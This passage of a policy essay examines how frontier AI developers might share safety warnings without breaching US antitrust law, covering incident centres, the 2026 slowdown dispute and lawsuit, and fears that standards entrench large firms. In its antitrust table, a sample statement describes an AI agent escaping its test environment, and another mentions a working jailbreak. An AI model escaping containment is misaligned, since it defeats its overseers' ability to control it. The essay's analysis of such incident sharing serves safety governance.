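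*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes dedicated, trusted systems through which AI companies, other industries and government would exchange threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere helped rank possible priorities for AI security, and sharing information and incidents came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that several recommendations could increase demand for those services. This conflict of interest is less of a concern for information sharing than for their advice on audits and security testing, which one of the companies already sells.

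Finance and energy already have centres that collect warnings from members and pass them on. The electricity industry's centre belongs to the organisation that sets and enforces reliability standards for the North American grid, but it works separately from the enforcement staff. An AI centre could use the same separation if the government ran it. Getting companies to contribute would be harder. The food industry's centre closed because its members shared too little, and an AI centre would have only a few large developers as members. If two of them stopped sending reports, it could lose much of its information. With so few members, it would also be hard to hide where a report came from.

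### Which exchanges antitrust law threatens

Developers may also avoid sharing safety information because of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anticompetitive agreements. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

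Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* considers four ways joint safety work might break the law: by limiting output, fixing prices, dividing markets or exchanging competitively sensitive information. Safety work seldom requires companies to discuss prices or divide up customers, so the main concerns are limiting output and exchanging sensitive information. One form of cooperation Felstead lists is an agreement to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Such an agreement resembles a promise to limit output, even if the reason for it is good.

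Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* likens technical warnings about threats and vulnerabilities to the exchanges that the federal antitrust agencies approved for cybersecurity in 2014. According to the paper, discussions of capabilities, release dates, investment in training or the pace of innovation carry more antitrust risk. The table applies this distinction to things one developer might tell another.

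| Statement | Antitrust risk | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Our agent escaped its test environment through this gap." | Low | Each company can decide for itself what to do |
| "This jailbreak works on our model and probably on yours." | Low | It helps both companies protect their products |
| "Our next model is twice as good at hacking." | Higher | It reveals the strength of a future product |
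| "We plan to release it in March." | High | Rivals could adjust their own release dates |
| "We will hold our release back if you hold back yours." | Highest | It is an agreement to limit output |

The Forum's agreement lets members tell one another about dangerous capabilities, so it covers some higher-risk information. Its limits on how members use that information help, but a company that knows how capable another member's next model is may find it hard to ignore that knowledge when planning its own.

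An agreement that limits competition may be illegal even if its motive is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. AI developers who share warnings could argue that they are not suppressing competition, but that defence would be much harder to make for an agreed slowdown.

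Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can discourage useful cooperation, even if the companies would win. He proposes protecting companies through an act of Congress modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research, and through guidance from regulators. Anthropic asked for guidance in 2024. In the same year, regulators withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

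The National Cooperative Research and Production Act would help only in part. It makes courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures. If a venture has notified the government, the Act also limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of three times that loss. Holland & Knight considers the Act only partial protection for agreements to slow development.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

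In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated safety discussions between developers, or at least enabled them. The government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Lehane then confirmed that OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

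On September 18, four paying chatbot customers of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google sued the companies in federal court in California. *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which made subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

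The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and their complaint contains no leaked documents (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and the companies' decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

The public statements alone seem fairly weak evidence of an agreement to limit output. Altman agreed that developers needed to "pace the frontier", but his specific promise was to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which doesn't require OpenAI to delay any release. The private talks may matter more, but the public doesn't know what the companies discussed. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but that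 ruling didn't decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

Amodei and OpenAI can both be partly right, because companies probably don't need a waiver to exchange technical warnings but might well need one to agree on the pace of development. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

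In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked unnamed antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it plans to challenge a proposal. Guidance tells companies how the agencies intend to act and may persuade a court, but, as *Buist* shows, it doesn't stop customers from suing.

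Only Congress can reliably close that gap. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take data from AI companies. Claims Journal reported in September that their bill had become part of the annual defence bill, but Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year. The exemption would mostly cover exchanges that the agencies already consider low-risk, but it could protect companies from private lawsuits over those exchanges without letting competitors agree on release dates.

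AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senior staff at several developers gave one argument for it in a July 2026 statement, which described intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone. But on November 30 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own voluntary decisions to pause the testing and release of models (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). These decisions show that a company can pause without a pact, although it may not be willing to pause for long if its rivals continue.

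The White House accord complicates the dispute because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. This gives them a public reason to meet, but it does not exempt them from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval of oil companies' scheme to raise prices did not give the companies immunity. Under the accord, companies can probably discuss how to test a model's controls with fairly little legal risk, but they should be much more careful about discussing when to release it.

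Antitrust law also makes it harder for an industry body to penalise a company that fails its standards. If the largest developers jointly excluded such a company, it could accuse them of an illegal boycott. A regulator that imposed the same penalty under a statute would not have this problem.

### Whether industry bodies entrench the largest firms

Critics fear that the largest developers will use safety standards to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the proposal in Amodei's essay to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The newspaper has an interest in the matter, since the essay also called for slowing China's progress, but it is fair to ask who writes the rules.

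A standard can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. For example, an outside audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue from a developer with sales of $10 billion, but 10% from one with sales of $50 million. Members of a closed group also learn about dangers before everyone else. If the leading companies agreed to slow down together, they would worry less about losing their lead to one another.

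Companies have misused safety standards in this way before. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, kept a plastic rival out of an influential safety code by recruiting people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the plastic product, which lost narrowly. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give the steel maker that had been sued immunity from antitrust law. The case supports the critics' fears, but it also shows that existing law can punish this kind of abuse, which is a reason not to grant a broad exemption.

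Supporters of industry bodies reply that only a few companies build the most capable models, so rules for those companies need not burden everyone else. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this small number makes frontier development easier to track for legal purposes, and that the leaders' practices are likely to become a benchmark for other companies. California's revenue threshold already spares smaller developers its heaviest duties. The benchmark could also give small companies tested methods that they couldn't afford to develop. But if customers or insurers insist on it, it could become a barrier even without a legal requirement.

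The entrenchment objection is persuasive against a private agreement on pace or a standard that only large companies can afford to meet. It is much weaker against sharing warnings, if smaller companies can receive them too. An incident centre could charge members according to their revenue and send urgent warnings to any developer that might have the same fault, including non-members. Some developers would benefit without paying, but the warnings would also help their customers. Larger developers could also give smaller ones access to computing power for safety tests, which is on Felstead's list of forms of cooperation.
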